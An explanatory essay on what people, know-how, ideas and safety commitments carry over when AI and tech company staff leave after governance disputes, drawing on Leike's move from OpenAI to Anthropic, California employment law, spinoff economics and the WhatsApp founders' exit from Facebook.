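# What happens to researchers, ideas and safety teams when AI companies split over governance

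## What can leave a company with its people, and what stays

Jan Leike led research at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, on alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. He resigned in May 2024, complaining that the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He joined a rival, Anthropic, later that month. Mobile World Live, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI had dissolved his team by then.

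When founders or senior staff leave a technology company after a governance dispute, what goes with them and what stays? What happens to the safety work they leave behind, and does their concern for safety last in the new place? A governance dispute is a conflict over who controls a company and which aims bind it, rather than over pay or a single project. A split is the departure that follows, whether of one person or a group. Some leavers join an existing rival, as Leike did. Others found a new company in the same industry, called a spinoff, and economists have modelled how disagreement inside the old firm (the parent company) leads to spinoffs.

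### Five things that can move

A split can move people, know-how, published ideas, safety priorities and commitments. Different rules apply to each, and much of the confusion about these departures comes from treating them all as "talent".

People are the easiest to track, because a job change has a date and a destination. A researcher usually works at one company at a time, so when a rival hires one, the old employer loses them. OpenAI's Superalignment team lost both its leaders in the same month, when Leike and Ilya Sutskever quit.

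Know-how is practical knowledge that people have only partly written down, such as how to train a large model. An engineer who has spent a year finding out why big training runs fail takes that experience to the next job, but the colleagues who shared the work still have theirs. A single departure therefore tends to copy know-how rather than remove it. The old company loses it when everyone who held some piece of it leaves, which is one reason to look at whether people left alone or together.

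When researchers change companies, access to their published ideas hardly changes. In December 2023 Leike's team at OpenAI released a paper on experiments in which a less powerful AI model controlled a more powerful one (Fortune, 2024). In this approach, called weak-to-strong generalisation, the weak model stands in for a human supervisor who knows less than the system being supervised. Leike listed it among his new team's subjects at Anthropic, in a post quoted in Fortune's newsletter *Eye on AI* (2024). Anthropic could have adopted the method without hiring him, and OpenAI lost nothing when he continued with it. Finding a published method at a leaver's new employer is therefore poor evidence that the split moved it. He could still bring unpublished knowledge, for instance of which variants had already failed.

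A safety priority is the weight that a person or company gives to preventing harm when it conflicts with speed or revenue. People who leave a company take their own priorities with them, but whether those priorities have any effect at the next company depends on the authority that comes with the job. Leike was to report to Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and Data Phoenix wrote that the company's existing researchers in scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check themselves) would report to Leike. Someone with the same convictions who joined a company without such a group would have started with no staff.

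Commitments are priorities fixed in a published policy, budget, contract, legal structure or product design. Any obligation they create falls on the company, so it remains when people leave. OpenAI had pledged 20% of its computing power to Leike's team. Fortune's sources said that the company never delivered it, that superiors routinely refused the team's requests for extra capacity, and that the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. When OpenAI dissolved the team, the pledge no longer had a recipient. But the refusals came while Leike still worked there, so his exit did not cause the failure. A public promise that nobody outside the company can enforce may lapse even if all its supporters stay.

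### What the law lets a leaver take

Most of the companies concerned have their main offices in California, where the law gives people unusual freedom to change employers. The central rule, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16600*, makes a contract void to the extent that it restrains anyone from a lawful profession, trade or business. It applies to non-compete clauses in employment contracts, however narrowly they are drafted. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5*, these clauses are unenforceable wherever they were signed. An employer who even tries to enforce one commits a civil violation, and the employee can sue for damages and recover legal fees if they win.

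A safety researcher can therefore resign on Friday and start the same work at a direct competitor on Monday. Founders have less freedom if they sell their business, because an exception in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16601* lets a seller make a binding promise to the buyer not to run a similar one. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, the promise holds only in the area where the business operated and only while the buyer carries on a similar business.

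Trade-secret law governs what she may take with her. Under the federal statute, reproduced by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because competitors do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The statute covers "tangible or intangible" information, so a training recipe that exists only in an engineer's memory can qualify. Stealing a trade secret for someone else's economic benefit, knowing that the theft will injure the owner, is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. The owner can also sue for damages, which the court can as much as triple if the taking was wilful and malicious.

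Know-how and trade secrets therefore overlap, and the law looks at conduct to keep trade secret protection from covering all know-how. Misappropriation means acquiring a secret by improper means, or disclosing or using it without consent in breach of a duty; reverse engineering and independent derivation are lawful. A court may order a former employee not to use a secret, but under the federal provision (official text on GovInfo), it may not stop her from taking a job, and any conditions it sets must be based on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely on "the information the person knows". Some states favour employers more and accept a theory of "inevitable disclosure", which holds that a person whose new job is similar enough will inevitably use the old employer's secrets. California rejects the theory because its courts reason that it would indirectly impose non-competes, as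 Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* explains. In California, merely possessing a secret is also not misappropriation, and a plaintiff who sues the new employer must show what that employer did. Elon Musk's company xAI failed on this point in its suit against OpenAI, which a federal judge dismissed in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026).

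A safety researcher who leaves may continue the same line of research, use anything published, and apply the judgement she has built up. She may not take code, internal test sets or unreleased results. Using a secret technique she has memorised is legally no safer than using one she copied to a memory stick, though it is harder to prove. Mondaq's *California’s Non-Compete Ban (And The Apple v. OpenAI Feud) Are Reshaping Competition* describes trade-secret claims as rapidly replacing non-competes, and cites Apple's allegation that hardware staff who moved to OpenAI kept and used confidential designs and supplier data. In Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, lawyers say much the same about AI companies in general.

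Confidentiality duties cover more than trade secrets because they come from a contract, and the parties can define them broadly. The California Civil Rights Department (2022) advises that an employment agreement may forbid disclosure of trade secrets, proprietary information and any confidential information unrelated to unlawful acts in the workplace. An internal test showing that a model behaves dangerously could easily be covered by such a term, even if no competitor would pay for it. A former researcher may say that she thought the company was careless, but she may have to withhold the result that convinced her.

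The law makes a few narrow exceptions to that duty. Federal law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, or who file it under seal in court. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, adds a protection meant for AI staff. According to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, its reporting duties took effect in January 2026 for developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and companies must tell covered employees about their rights and give them an anonymous way to report. The statute's text, on Counsel Stack, forbids any contract that prevents a covered employee from disclosing qualifying information to the state Attorney General, a federal authority,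 a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate. According to the National Law Review's summary, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act. This is broader than the federal rule because a catastrophic risk need not involve a violation of law.

Neither list of recipients includes journalists, the public or outside evaluators, the independent organisations that test developers' models or examine their safety work. At the start of October 2026 it emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers whom it accused of sharing confidential information with "a third-party AI safety organization", according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, which relayed a report in *The Wall Street Journal*. Khalid (2026), in *California's hi-tech whistleblower law falling short*, had already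 reported internet-freedom advocates' view that lobbying had weakened SB 53 until it no longer effectively protected whistleblowers. A federal bill would protect current and former staff and contractors who report an AI company's failure to respond to a specific danger. It was still pending in November 2026, after an attempt in late September to speed it through the Senate, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

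A non-disparagement clause forbids a former employee to criticise the company, even if every fact she relies on is already public. California requires any such clause that restricts talk about working conditions to state that the employee may still disclose unlawful acts, in wording that Casemine reproduces, but this exemption does not cover conduct that is reckless but lawful. In Britain the Employment Rights Act voids any term that would stop a protected disclosure, broadly a report in the public interest of crimes, legal breaches or dangers to health and safety. Even so, some staff at Google DeepMind in London found that their contracts barred them from criticising Google for life. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that a Google executive told staff on 30 October 2026 that the company would not enforce the clause against leavers,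 and that Google has removed the post-employment part for new hires but left existing contracts unchanged. That article and NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* both report that one employee doubted the clause was enforceable and thought it was there to intimidate. Such clauses do seem to work by intimidation, since few people will pay for a court case to find out whether they were free to speak.

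Vesting is the schedule by which promised shares become an employee's own. If a researcher's shares vest evenly over four years and she resigns after eighteen months, she keeps 37.5% of them and forfeits the rest, which at a fast-growing AI company can be worth many times her salary. She is free to leave but has a financial reason to wait, and a colleague who joined earlier can afford to object sooner. California now limits employers' power to claw back cash bonuses. Under a provision published by Counsel Stack, where repayment is allowed, the amount must shrink in proportion to the time served, over a retention period of at most two years. Epstein Becker Green notes that a worker who faces an unlawful term can claim at least $5,000. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements put a leaver's already vested shares at risk if she refused to promise not to criticise the company.

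### Five questions for each split

The splits at WhatsApp, Google, OpenAI and xAI differ in size, decade and technology. Asking the same things of each makes them comparable:

1. What was the dispute over control, and which aim was at stake?
2. Who left, alone or together, and where did they go?
3. What did they carry: know-how, a priority, a plan for a different kind of company?
4. What happened to the safety work they left behind? Did it keep its staff, its budget and someone senior to defend it?
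5. Did the priority last in the new place once it began to cost money or time?

The fourth question is often the hardest to answer from public evidence, because companies announce new teams but seldom announce that an old one has shrunk, and reassigned staff may carry on the same work under another name. The fifth takes time to answer, since nearly every new company keeps to its founding purpose in its first year. A better test comes when a large customer, an investor or a competitor's launch gives the company a reason to depart from that purpose. By then the founders either have fixed their priority in a commitment or are relying on their own resolve.

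### Why stated reasons are weak evidence

Almost every account of a split starts with what the people who left said about it, and they usually have interests of their own. Data Phoenix noted that Leike used the announcement of his new job to recruit. His new employer also stood to gain, as Fortune's newsletter observed that distrust of OpenAI might be helping rivals such as Anthropic attract researchers. His complaint may still be true, but a resignation over principle has value in the labour market, and someone with several reasons for leaving (a better offer, a lost argument, a bad relationship with a manager) will tend to mention the one that reflects best on them.

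Companies have the opposite interest. When OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, a spokesperson said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", while a member of Congress said the company seemed to be firing whistleblowers. Both descriptions could be true. OpenAI named neither the outside organisation nor the information, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the breach was or whether there was a danger to report.

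Non-disparagement clauses further distort the public record of why people leave. Someone bound by one may say nothing, or say that she is leaving to spend time with her family, and outsiders can't tell her silence from contentment. The reasons that become public come disproportionately from people who never signed such a clause, could afford to break it, or were angry enough not to care.

Better evidence comes from what people wrote before the split, what they said under oath, and what they gave up to leave. Budgets and staff numbers also help, since neither side produced them for the argument. In Leike's case, Fortune's reporting that his team was refused computing power supports his complaint, but less firmly than it first appears to, because the sources were anonymous and may well have been on his side of the dispute. The two executives they named, Bob McGrew and Mira Murati, did not respond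 to requests for comment. It is fair to conclude that the team and its superiors fought over computing power and that the team lost. Only Leike could know whether he would have stayed if it had won.

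## Why disagreement makes people leave

Jan Leike left OpenAI after his team lost a dispute over computing power, but most people who lose an argument at work stay. Economists who study spinoffs have asked when a disagreement becomes serious enough to make someone leave and found a rival. Klepper and Thompson's *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (2009) answers this most fully, with a mathematical model.

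The founders of leading spinoffs had often told their employers exactly what they wanted to do, and the employers had turned them down. *A General Theory of Employee Entrepreneurship* (Ganco, Kaul and Raffiee, 2018) also points to growing evidence that employees often disclose their ideas and leave when the firm shows no interest. Many earlier theories assumed instead that an employee who discovers something valuable keeps it secret, doubting that the employer will pay a fair price for it, and leaves to exploit it alone.

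### How the model works

A firm has to choose a strategy, which the model reduces to a number x, without knowing the best value, θ. The firm's value is

v = A − (θ − x)²

where A is what it would be worth with exactly the right strategy. Because the formula squares the error, small mistakes cost little and large ones a great deal.

The managers start with the same best guess about θ. In each period, every manager receives noisy evidence, tells the others what he now believes, and revises his belief after hearing theirs. The firm then follows an average of their beliefs, weighted by each manager's influence.

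If Δ is the gap between the strategy a manager thinks best and the one the firm follows, he believes the firm loses Δ² by not following his strategy. He leaves to found his own company once Δ² is at least k, the cost of founding it.

Rational colleagues who speak honestly and know how reliable each other's evidence is should end up with the same belief. To explain why disagreement persists, Klepper and Thompson assume that one manager has better evidence than his colleagues and that they cannot tell. He gives his evidence extra weight, while they count it as equal to their own.

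To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose five managers must decide how many weeks to test each product before release. Four of them have evidence that points to 4 weeks, and the head of testing has evidence that points to 14. Her evidence is four times as precise as any colleague's, so she gives it half of the total weight and splits the other half among the four, which gives 9 weeks (½ × 14 + ½ × 4). Her colleagues weight all five equally and get 6. If all five managers have the same influence, the firm settles on 6.6 weeks (0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 9). That is 2.4 weeks less than she thinks is right, and the square of that gap is 5.76. If each unit of the squared gap is worth $1 million, she thinks the firm is wasting $5.76 million. Founding her own company would cost her $8 million, so she stays.

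Then a new chief executive stops consulting her. Her influence falls to zero, the firm moves to 6 weeks, her gap grows to 3, and its square, 9, now exceeds 8. She leaves. She has learned nothing new about testing in the meantime; only her influence has changed. (The sums assume that the managers have enough evidence for their starting guesses no longer to matter.)

Unvested shares effectively raise k, and an eager investor lowers it. The rule also leaves out the chance that next month's evidence will persuade her colleagues, which is a reason to wait.

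The decision to leave depends on what the manager believes, whether or not she is right. In this version of the model she is better informed, so her new company's success is, as Klepper and Thompson admit, "virtually built into the model". They mention other models, including one of their own, in which everyone is overconfident in their own evidence. A manager who is mistaken but sure of herself leaves under the same rule. So a split over safety is not evidence that the people who left judged the danger correctly.

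The managers in the model also all share a goal and disagree only about how to reach it, while people in a governance dispute may have different goals. Better sales figures will not change the mind of someone who thinks a company should give up revenue to prevent harm, so there is less reason to expect such a dispute to fade as evidence comes in.

### Evidence from cars, lasers and computer chips

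Klepper and Thompson designed the model to account for five patterns that earlier studies had found across industries.

| Pattern | Why the model produces it | Where studies found it |
|---|---|---|
| Spinoffs are most likely when the parent is middle-aged | Managers begin with the same guess, drift apart, and come together again as evidence accumulates | Cars, lasers, semiconductors and law firms, with a peak at about age 14; not disk drives or tyres |
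| Spinoffs cluster around takeovers and new chief executives | Some managers lose influence, or the best strategy changes | Cars, lasers, biotechnology and semiconductors |
| Better firms have more spinoffs | The well-informed dissident improves the firm before leaving it | Cars, tyres, lasers, semiconductors and disk drives |
| Better firms have better spinoffs | The same person contributes to both | Cars, tyres, semiconductors, disk drives and law firms; not lasers |
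| Spinoffs do better than other new firms | The founder brings years of evidence | Cars, tyres, lasers, disk drives, medical devices and wine |

The economists knew these patterns before they built the model, so the fact that it matches them is weak evidence for it. Company histories support it more directly. Klepper and Thompson (2005), in *Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries*, report that spinoffs made up a fifth of the 725 companies that entered the car industry up to 1966. Thirteen of the spinoffs produced leading makes, and nine of those began when senior engineers or managers disagreed with the parent company about which cars to build or how to run the firm.

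One of the nine disputes took place at Olds Motor Works. Ransom Olds had given up control to a wealthy businessman, Samuel Smith, to pay for the company's move into cars. He then clashed with Smith and Smith's son over whether to build larger cars and whether to change the manufacturing process to reduce defects. The dispute forced him out in 1904, when the company was at its peak, and he founded Reo. Six of Olds Motor Works' seven spinoffs came after the dispute. By 1908 Olds Motor Works was no longer among the leading carmakers, and General Motors bought it.

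Of the 465 entrants to the laser industry whose origins researchers could trace, 69 were spinoffs. In five of the eight cases they examined closely, the founders left to develop a technology they had worked on at the parent company, which had chosen not to develop it. In the disk drive industry, spinoffs pioneered all five major innovations that made drives smaller between 1977 and 1997. Established firms had built prototypes of the smaller drives but abandoned them when their customers showed little interest. However, another study of the disk drive industry found that experienced firms were generally more likely to enter new markets, so these examples don't show that incumbents usually turn good ideas down.

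Fairchild Semiconductor, the first great company of Silicon Valley, was a spinoff that produced 24 spinoffs of its own. Eight senior employees of Shockley founded it in 1957 after a conflict with management, partly over silicon transistors. A defence contractor put up the money and later used its right to buy the company. Fairchild co-invented the integrated circuit, but its head of research, Gordon Moore, did not see the circuit's full potential, and in 1961 two groups left to found Amelco and Signetics. Charles Sporck, the head of production, left for National in 1967, frustrated that he had received little recognition and few share options. In 1968 Moore and Robert Noyce, who ran Fairchild, left to found Intel. They had fallen out with the distant owner, and Fairchild could not turn its new products into a business. A year later, the head of marketing founded AMD after clashing with a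 chief executive the owner had hired from Motorola.

Moore failed to back a good idea as a manager in 1961, and seven years later he was a frustrated dissident himself. Intel had six semiconductor spinoffs of its own. Klepper and Thompson write that it regarded such companies as parasites and went to great lengths to harass employees who left to start them.

Control was a frequent cause of these quarrels. Klepper and Thompson list thirteen leading semiconductor spinoffs in Silicon Valley up to 1986. In six of them, the founders were in conflict with a buyer or owner from another industry, or with a chief executive from outside. But the evidence comes partly from the founders, who, like anyone who leaves a company, have reasons to describe their departure as a matter of principle. The list also covers only successful companies, so it omits anyone who left over a bad idea and went bankrupt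 within a year.

### Leaving to start something, and leaving to carry on

Thompson and Chen (2011), in *Disagreements, employee spinoffs and the choice of technology*, point out that many founders leave to continue with something old. In their model, a team of managers uses one technology and is considering a switch to another of unknown value. An employee may leave to adopt the new technology because he believes in it and the firm does not. Or the firm may switch, and an employee may disagree so strongly that he pays to continue with the old technology elsewhere.

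In the laser industry, some employees left to start companies after their employers rejected a design or abandoned a product. Spectra-Physics studied ways to improve a laser for scanners and decided against making it smaller. A research manager who had worked on the project thought the smaller version had more promise, and he left with two others to found Uniphase, whose work led to hand-held scanners. Xerox abandoned one type of laser after an internal dispute, and the technical staff who founded Omnichrome continued making it.

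A split over safety could take either form. A researcher who leaves because the company refuses a safeguard it has never used resembles the founders of Uniphase. But most safety-motivated splits should look more like Omnichrome, at least to the people who leave, because they usually complain that the company once put caution first and no longer does. Whether they are right depends on what the company did before the change. A promise it never funded, like the computing power pledged to Leike's team, doesn't count as a practice it dropped. The same test applies to the former OpenAI staff who founded Anthropic.

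The parent company's loss also depends on whether the dispute is over a new safeguard or an old practice. A company that rejects a new safeguard continues as before, but if it is winding down an old practice and the remaining supporters leave, it loses the people who could have revived it.

### What a leaver carries, and what the old company loses

Most evidence on how knowledge moves with people comes from patents. A patent names its inventors and cites earlier patents, so researchers can follow an engineer from one employer to the next and see who builds on whose ideas. Almeida and Kogut traced citations to important semiconductor patents in *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (1999). They found that ideas tended to stay local only in certain regions, particularly Silicon Valley, and that inventors tended to build on local ideas more in regions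 where engineers often moved between local firms. In *Learning-by-Hiring* (2003), Song, Almeida and Wu found that engineers who moved from American to foreign firms drew on their former employer's ideas more often than their new colleagues did.

*Recruiting for Ideas* (Singh and Agrawal, 2010) tested whether hiring an inventor causes a company to use her earlier ideas more, since the company might hire her because it already wants to use them. The study paired patents whose inventors later changed employers with similar patents whose inventors had not joined the hiring firm, then compared how the firm's citations to each group changed after the move. Use of the recruit's earlier inventions rose by about 202%, from a very low base of 0.014 citations a year per patent to about 0.040. Almost half of the increase came from the recruit citing her own work, and her share shrank little over time.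 Only about a third came from inventors at the new firm who had not collaborated with her. Singh and Agrawal concede that their method does not fully establish causation, and patents cover little of what an AI safety team does. Still, the result suggests that a company that hires a safety researcher gets mainly her own further work, and could lose much of it if she leaves again.

Knowledge also flows back to the old employer. Corredoira and Rosenkopf, in *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot* (2010), found that semiconductor firms that lost employees became more likely to cite the patents of the firms that hired them. The effect was stronger when the firms were far apart, presumably because nearby firms had other ways to learn about each other's work.

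The old company may still suffer. In *High-Performer Mobility to Entrepreneurship and Parent-Firm Performance*, Gjerløv-Juel and Dahl (2022) followed 30,911 Danish firms from 2000 to 2013, all with at least ten employees for much of the period. They defined high performers as the best-paid quarter of each firm's staff and recorded 397,450 departures by high performers, of which 8,299 led to spinoffs. When the share of high performers who left, for any destination, rose by one percentage point, the firm's expected time to failure fell by about 2%. Departures to spinoffs harmed survival more when the people leaving had worked at the firm longer. Larger spinoffs also appeared to do more harm, but the difference disappeared when Gjerløv-Juel and Dahl controlled for length of service. The results for sales were less clear, and in some estimates sales rose after long-serving employees left.

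American law firms show a similar pattern. Campbell, Ganco and colleagues (2009) used census records that link employees to employers and found that high earners were less likely to leave than low earners, but more likely to go to a new firm if they did. Departures to new firms hurt the old employer more than moves to established ones. But good staff may leave because they see trouble coming, and this kind of data can't rule that out. Olds and Fairchild, for example, were already in decline when most of their spinoffs appeared.

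McKendrick, Wade and Jaffee are more optimistic in *A Good Riddance*, a study of disk-drive makers. They accept that departures disrupt a company but think the harm is overstated, because losing people can help a company drop old habits and adapt. That might be good for its technology but bad for safety, if the old habits included careful testing. These researchers measured survival, sales and patents, not safety, and a company could lose its whole safety team and still sell more the next year.

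### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond to an organisation in decline. They can leave (exit) or stay and object (voice). Economists had usually trusted in exit, since a firm that loses customers has a reason to improve. Hirschman thought exit could also remove the pressure to improve, which is a reason to expect particular damage to whatever the leavers cared about most.

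He argued that when a price rises, the first customers to leave are those who barely thought the product worth buying. When quality falls, the people who care most about quality leave first if they have a better alternative. They are also the people who would have complained most effectively. His examples included parents who move their children from a declining state school to a private one. The state school loses the parents most likely to fight to improve it, while those who remain are less demanding or have nowhere else to go.

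Hirschman wrote mostly about customers and members, but his reasoning also applies to staff. In the invented example, the head of testing leaves because her view is furthest from the company's. Her colleagues had settled on 6 weeks only because they took her evidence into account. Once she stops supplying it, they will rely on their own evidence, and the firm will gradually move towards 4 weeks. The colleague who would have supported her in the next argument now has to argue alone.

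The possibility of exit can also strengthen voice, because managers listen more carefully to someone who could easily leave. Hirschman saw loyalty as useful because it delays departure long enough for the threat of leaving to work. An employee who resigns can no longer use that threat. The resignation may shock the company into changing course, but it may also rid managers of someone they considered a nuisance.

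Hirschman also noticed that people can't escape harms that reach everyone by leaving the organisation that causes them. A customer who switches brands escapes the bad one, but someone who leaves an organisation whose conduct affects the public still has to live with the results, which may get worse without her. An AI researcher who fears a catastrophe is in this position. In Klepper and Thompson's model, the founder recovers the whole loss from the disagreement by following her own strategy in her own company. But founding a careful company doesn't protect the researcher from an accident at the careless one, so her fear gives her a reason to stay as well as a reason to go.

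### Three predictions for safety

A split could spread safety practices by giving people who kept losing arguments a company where they make the decisions. If customers accept its product with stricter safeguards, the parent can no longer say that such safeguards are commercially impossible. The parent can also copy them for less than the spinoff spent developing them. Klepper and Thompson expect parents to imitate successful spinoffs, and the patent evidence shows that knowledge returns to firms that lost staff. This imitation depends on commercial success, however, so it should work best for safeguards that customers notice and worst for those that mainly delay a release.

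The argument that exits make the parent company less safe starts from Hirschman. The parent keeps its computers, its customers and most of its know-how, but loses the people who were willing to object. It cannot easily replace them because cautious applicants now prefer the spinoff, and it has a new competitor to race against. If the danger comes mainly from the least careful of the leading companies, better practice at the spinoff does not make up for worse practice at the parent. The argument is weaker if the objectors had lost all influence before they left.

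Competition could also make the parent and spinoff more alike. They sell to the same customers, raise money from the same investors, obey the same laws and hire from the same small group of people. Sociologists such as DiMaggio and Powell have long seen staff moves as an important way that practices spread among competitors. Whenever a rival releases something first, the spinoff loses money by being cautious, while the parent cannot be much less careful than customers and regulators will tolerate. After some years, the founders' reasons for leaving would explain little about how either company behaves. The standard the companies converge on could be higher or lower than the parent's old one. On a small scale, Intel, itself a spinoff, came to act like a parent in how it treated its own departing employees.

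The order of events helps to tell these outcomes apart. If safety practices spread, they appear first at the spinoff and the parent later adopts them. If the split drains safety capacity from the parent, the parent should soon have fewer safety staff, a smaller safety budget and a lower-ranking person speaking for safety. If the two companies settle on a lower standard, the spinoff drops a commitment it had made. More than one of these can happen at once, because a company's safety methods and its safety team's authority can change independently. For example, a parent could adopt the spinoff's published tests in the same year that it closes the team with the power to stop a release when a model fails them.

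## WhatsApp's founders leave Facebook

Brian Acton and Jan Koum launched the messaging app WhatsApp in 2009 and sold it to Facebook, now Meta, in 2014. The price was $19 billion in cash and stock, according to CBS News. Acton left in 2017 and Koum in 2018, after disputes over how the app should make money and handle its users' data. They worried about a loss of privacy, and no safety team was involved. But enough time has passed to see what Facebook did with the founders' priorities after they left. It kept their encryption and eventually dropped their ban on advertising.

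### What Facebook promised

At Meta's antitrust trial in 2025, lawyers showed a note in Acton's handwriting that read "No Ads! No Games! No Gimmicks!" (NDTV). The founders wanted to charge users $1 a year instead. Acton said in a talk at Stanford that a billion users would have brought in $1 billion a year (Fortune, 2019). WhatsApp was far from earning that when he sold it, and had lost about $138 million in 2013. An expert for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency suing Meta, thought the founders would have had to face reality, MLex reported. Neeraj Arora, a former WhatsApp executive, testified that the two founders had not discussed advertising.

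Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, assured the founders at the time of the sale that he would not put advertising in the app, according to a source quoted in *The Wall Street Journal*'s *Behind the Messy, Expensive Split Between Facebook and WhatsApp’s Founders* (2018). Acton's testimony makes that assurance look weaker. *Did WhatsApp really need Meta?* (Feiner, 2025) reports that he conceded he had sold without a firm commitment against advertising, and that Facebook's offer had probably reflected plans for it. His admission deserves more weight than most founders' statements about a sale because he made it under oath and it doesn't flatter him.

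The founders' one written protection was a contract clause that let them claim unvested shares early if Facebook imposed new ways of making money from WhatsApp, such as advertising. But the clause only made it more expensive for Facebook to break its word. The compensation would have gone to the founders, and users got nothing they could enforce.

The promise of independence was even vaguer. Acton told *Forbes* that Zuckerberg regarded WhatsApp as a product group like Instagram, according to BGR. The founders also moved the app to Facebook's data centres. Acton testified that they did so to make sure Facebook would keep running it after they left.

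### Encryption and data sharing in 2016

WhatsApp finished introducing end-to-end encryption in April 2016. The sender's phone scrambles each message, and only the recipient's phone holds the key to unscramble it, so WhatsApp cannot read the messages its servers pass on. The encryption used an open-source protocol from Signal, a small messaging app run by the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike, and Signal's engineers helped to build it into WhatsApp.

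That August, WhatsApp changed its terms so that Facebook could link users' phone numbers to their Facebook identities. Feiner reports that Facebook had pressed for the change so that it could use the data for advertising unless users opted out. Encryption did not prevent this because it hides only the content of messages.

The change also exposed a misleading claim by Facebook. When it sought approval for the purchase in 2014, Facebook told regulators twice that it could not reliably match the two sets of accounts automatically. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017), the matching was already technically possible and Facebook staff knew it. The Commission called the breach "at least negligent" but reduced the fine because Facebook had cooperated.

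Some accounts go further than the Commission did. Privacy International's *WhatsApp founder deletes Facebook and tries to atone* says that Acton and Koum had told the EU there were no plans to merge data, and that Acton later learned Facebook already had such plans. The Commission found only that the matching was possible and that staff knew it was, not that Facebook planned to do it. It left the takeover in place because it had already considered in 2014 what would happen if Facebook could match users. It did not rule on whether the new terms broke privacy law. The penalty was under 1% of the purchase price and came with no order to undo anything, so Facebook had little reason to restore the old arrangement.

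### The argument over revenue

Acton proposed a metered service in which users would get a large number of free messages and then pay perhaps a tenth of a penny for each additional one. He thought it would work in every country without a sophisticated sales force. Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, replied that it wouldn't scale. Acton said in the *Forbes* interview, which Gruber (2018) excerpted, that he had told her she really meant it wouldn't make as much money.

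The two objections are more alike than Acton implied. At a tenth of a penny each, a user would have to send 1,000 paid messages to bring in the $1 that WhatsApp had once meant to charge per year. To raise $10 billion a year from a billion users, each would have to send about 27 paid messages a day on top of the free ones, and a charge gives people a reason to send fewer. Mobile Dev Memo's *Sheryl Sandberg is right* also agrees with her that metered access would not scale. Acton had a good case that metering could pay for WhatsApp, but Facebook had paid $19 billion for the company and wanted far more than enough to cover its running costs. At Stanford, he said of Facebook and Google, "They want multibillions of dollars."

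So the dispute was about the company's purpose, and better revenue forecasts would not have settled it. Acton acknowledged this in 2018, when he called Facebook's managers "good businesspeople" whose principles he did not necessarily share, in remarks reproduced in MIT Technology Review's *WhatsApp cofounder* (2018). He objected more to the aim of their plan than to its logic.

They also fought over a version of WhatsApp for businesses. Acton testified that he was "adamantly against" it because he feared it would weaken the encryption. Facebook launched it after he left.

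Acton testified that WhatsApp could have stayed with subscriptions, as its founders planned, if they had never sold it, according to The Star's *WhatsApp had no plans to vie with Facebook, co-founder says* (2025). He was confident it would have reached a billion users in about 18 months without Facebook. But he also said investors had wanted advertising before the sale, and no court has tested his claim. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), the judge ruled for Meta on the definition of the market and found WhatsApp irrelevant to that question.

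### What leaving cost the founders

Acton gave up an estimated $800 million to $900 million, depending on the source and presumably on the share price used. At the trial, an FTC lawyer told him the forfeited shares would now be worth $4 billion. When he left, he had tried to use the clause that allowed early vesting, but dropped the attempt after Facebook threatened to fight, according to *When forging new partnerships, get the fit right from the start*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation. The clause could therefore protect him only if he was willing to sue a company with far more lawyers.

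Koum's exit shows how vesting affects the timing of departures. Fortune (2018) reported from regulatory filings that he would forfeit 5.8 million shares, worth $997.5 million, if he left before 15 May. Further instalments were due in May, August and November. He announced his departure at the end of April but remained formally employed by Facebook until August, which reduced the loss to just over two million shares, worth about $400 million. ETCentric's *WhatsApp and Facebook Execs Split Over Business Strategy* notes that both founders would have received everything if they had stayed until November 2018.

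The sums the founders forfeited are good evidence that they cared about something other than money. They are weaker evidence of how much they cared, because each founder was already a billionaire and could lose several hundred million dollars without changing how he lived. Forfeiting a hundredth as much would be a greater sacrifice for an engineer with a mortgage.

According to the Harvard account, neither founder confronted Zuckerberg directly about how the partnership had gone, because they had concluded that they would lose and wanted to stay on good terms with him. Acton's loudest protest came months after he left, when he no longer had a say in the company's decisions. He urged people to delete Facebook during the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on as many as 87 million users. Koum also planned to give up his seat on Facebook's board,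 and a Facebook executive, Chris Daniels, took over WhatsApp.

### What Acton took to Signal

Acton put $50 million into Signal in 2018 and became executive chairman of its new non-profit foundation. The foundation's tax filings recorded the money as an interest-free loan, though press reports called it a donation. The loan had grown to about $105 million by the end of 2018 and is due in 2068.

Acton brought money, experience of running a service for hundreds of millions of people, and a conviction about advertising. The people he was joining had built the encryption protocol that already protected WhatsApp's 1.5 billion users, as *Forbes* pointed out in a passage quoted in *WhatsApp Cofounder Brian Acton Gives The Inside Story On #DeleteFacebook* (pbokelly, 2018). Facebook Messenger, Skype and Google's Allo also offered it as an option. The most valuable piece of safety technology in this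 story had therefore passed from a tiny organisation to a giant one before either founder resigned. Nobody had to change employer for this to happen, because Marlinspike had published the protocol and was willing to help.
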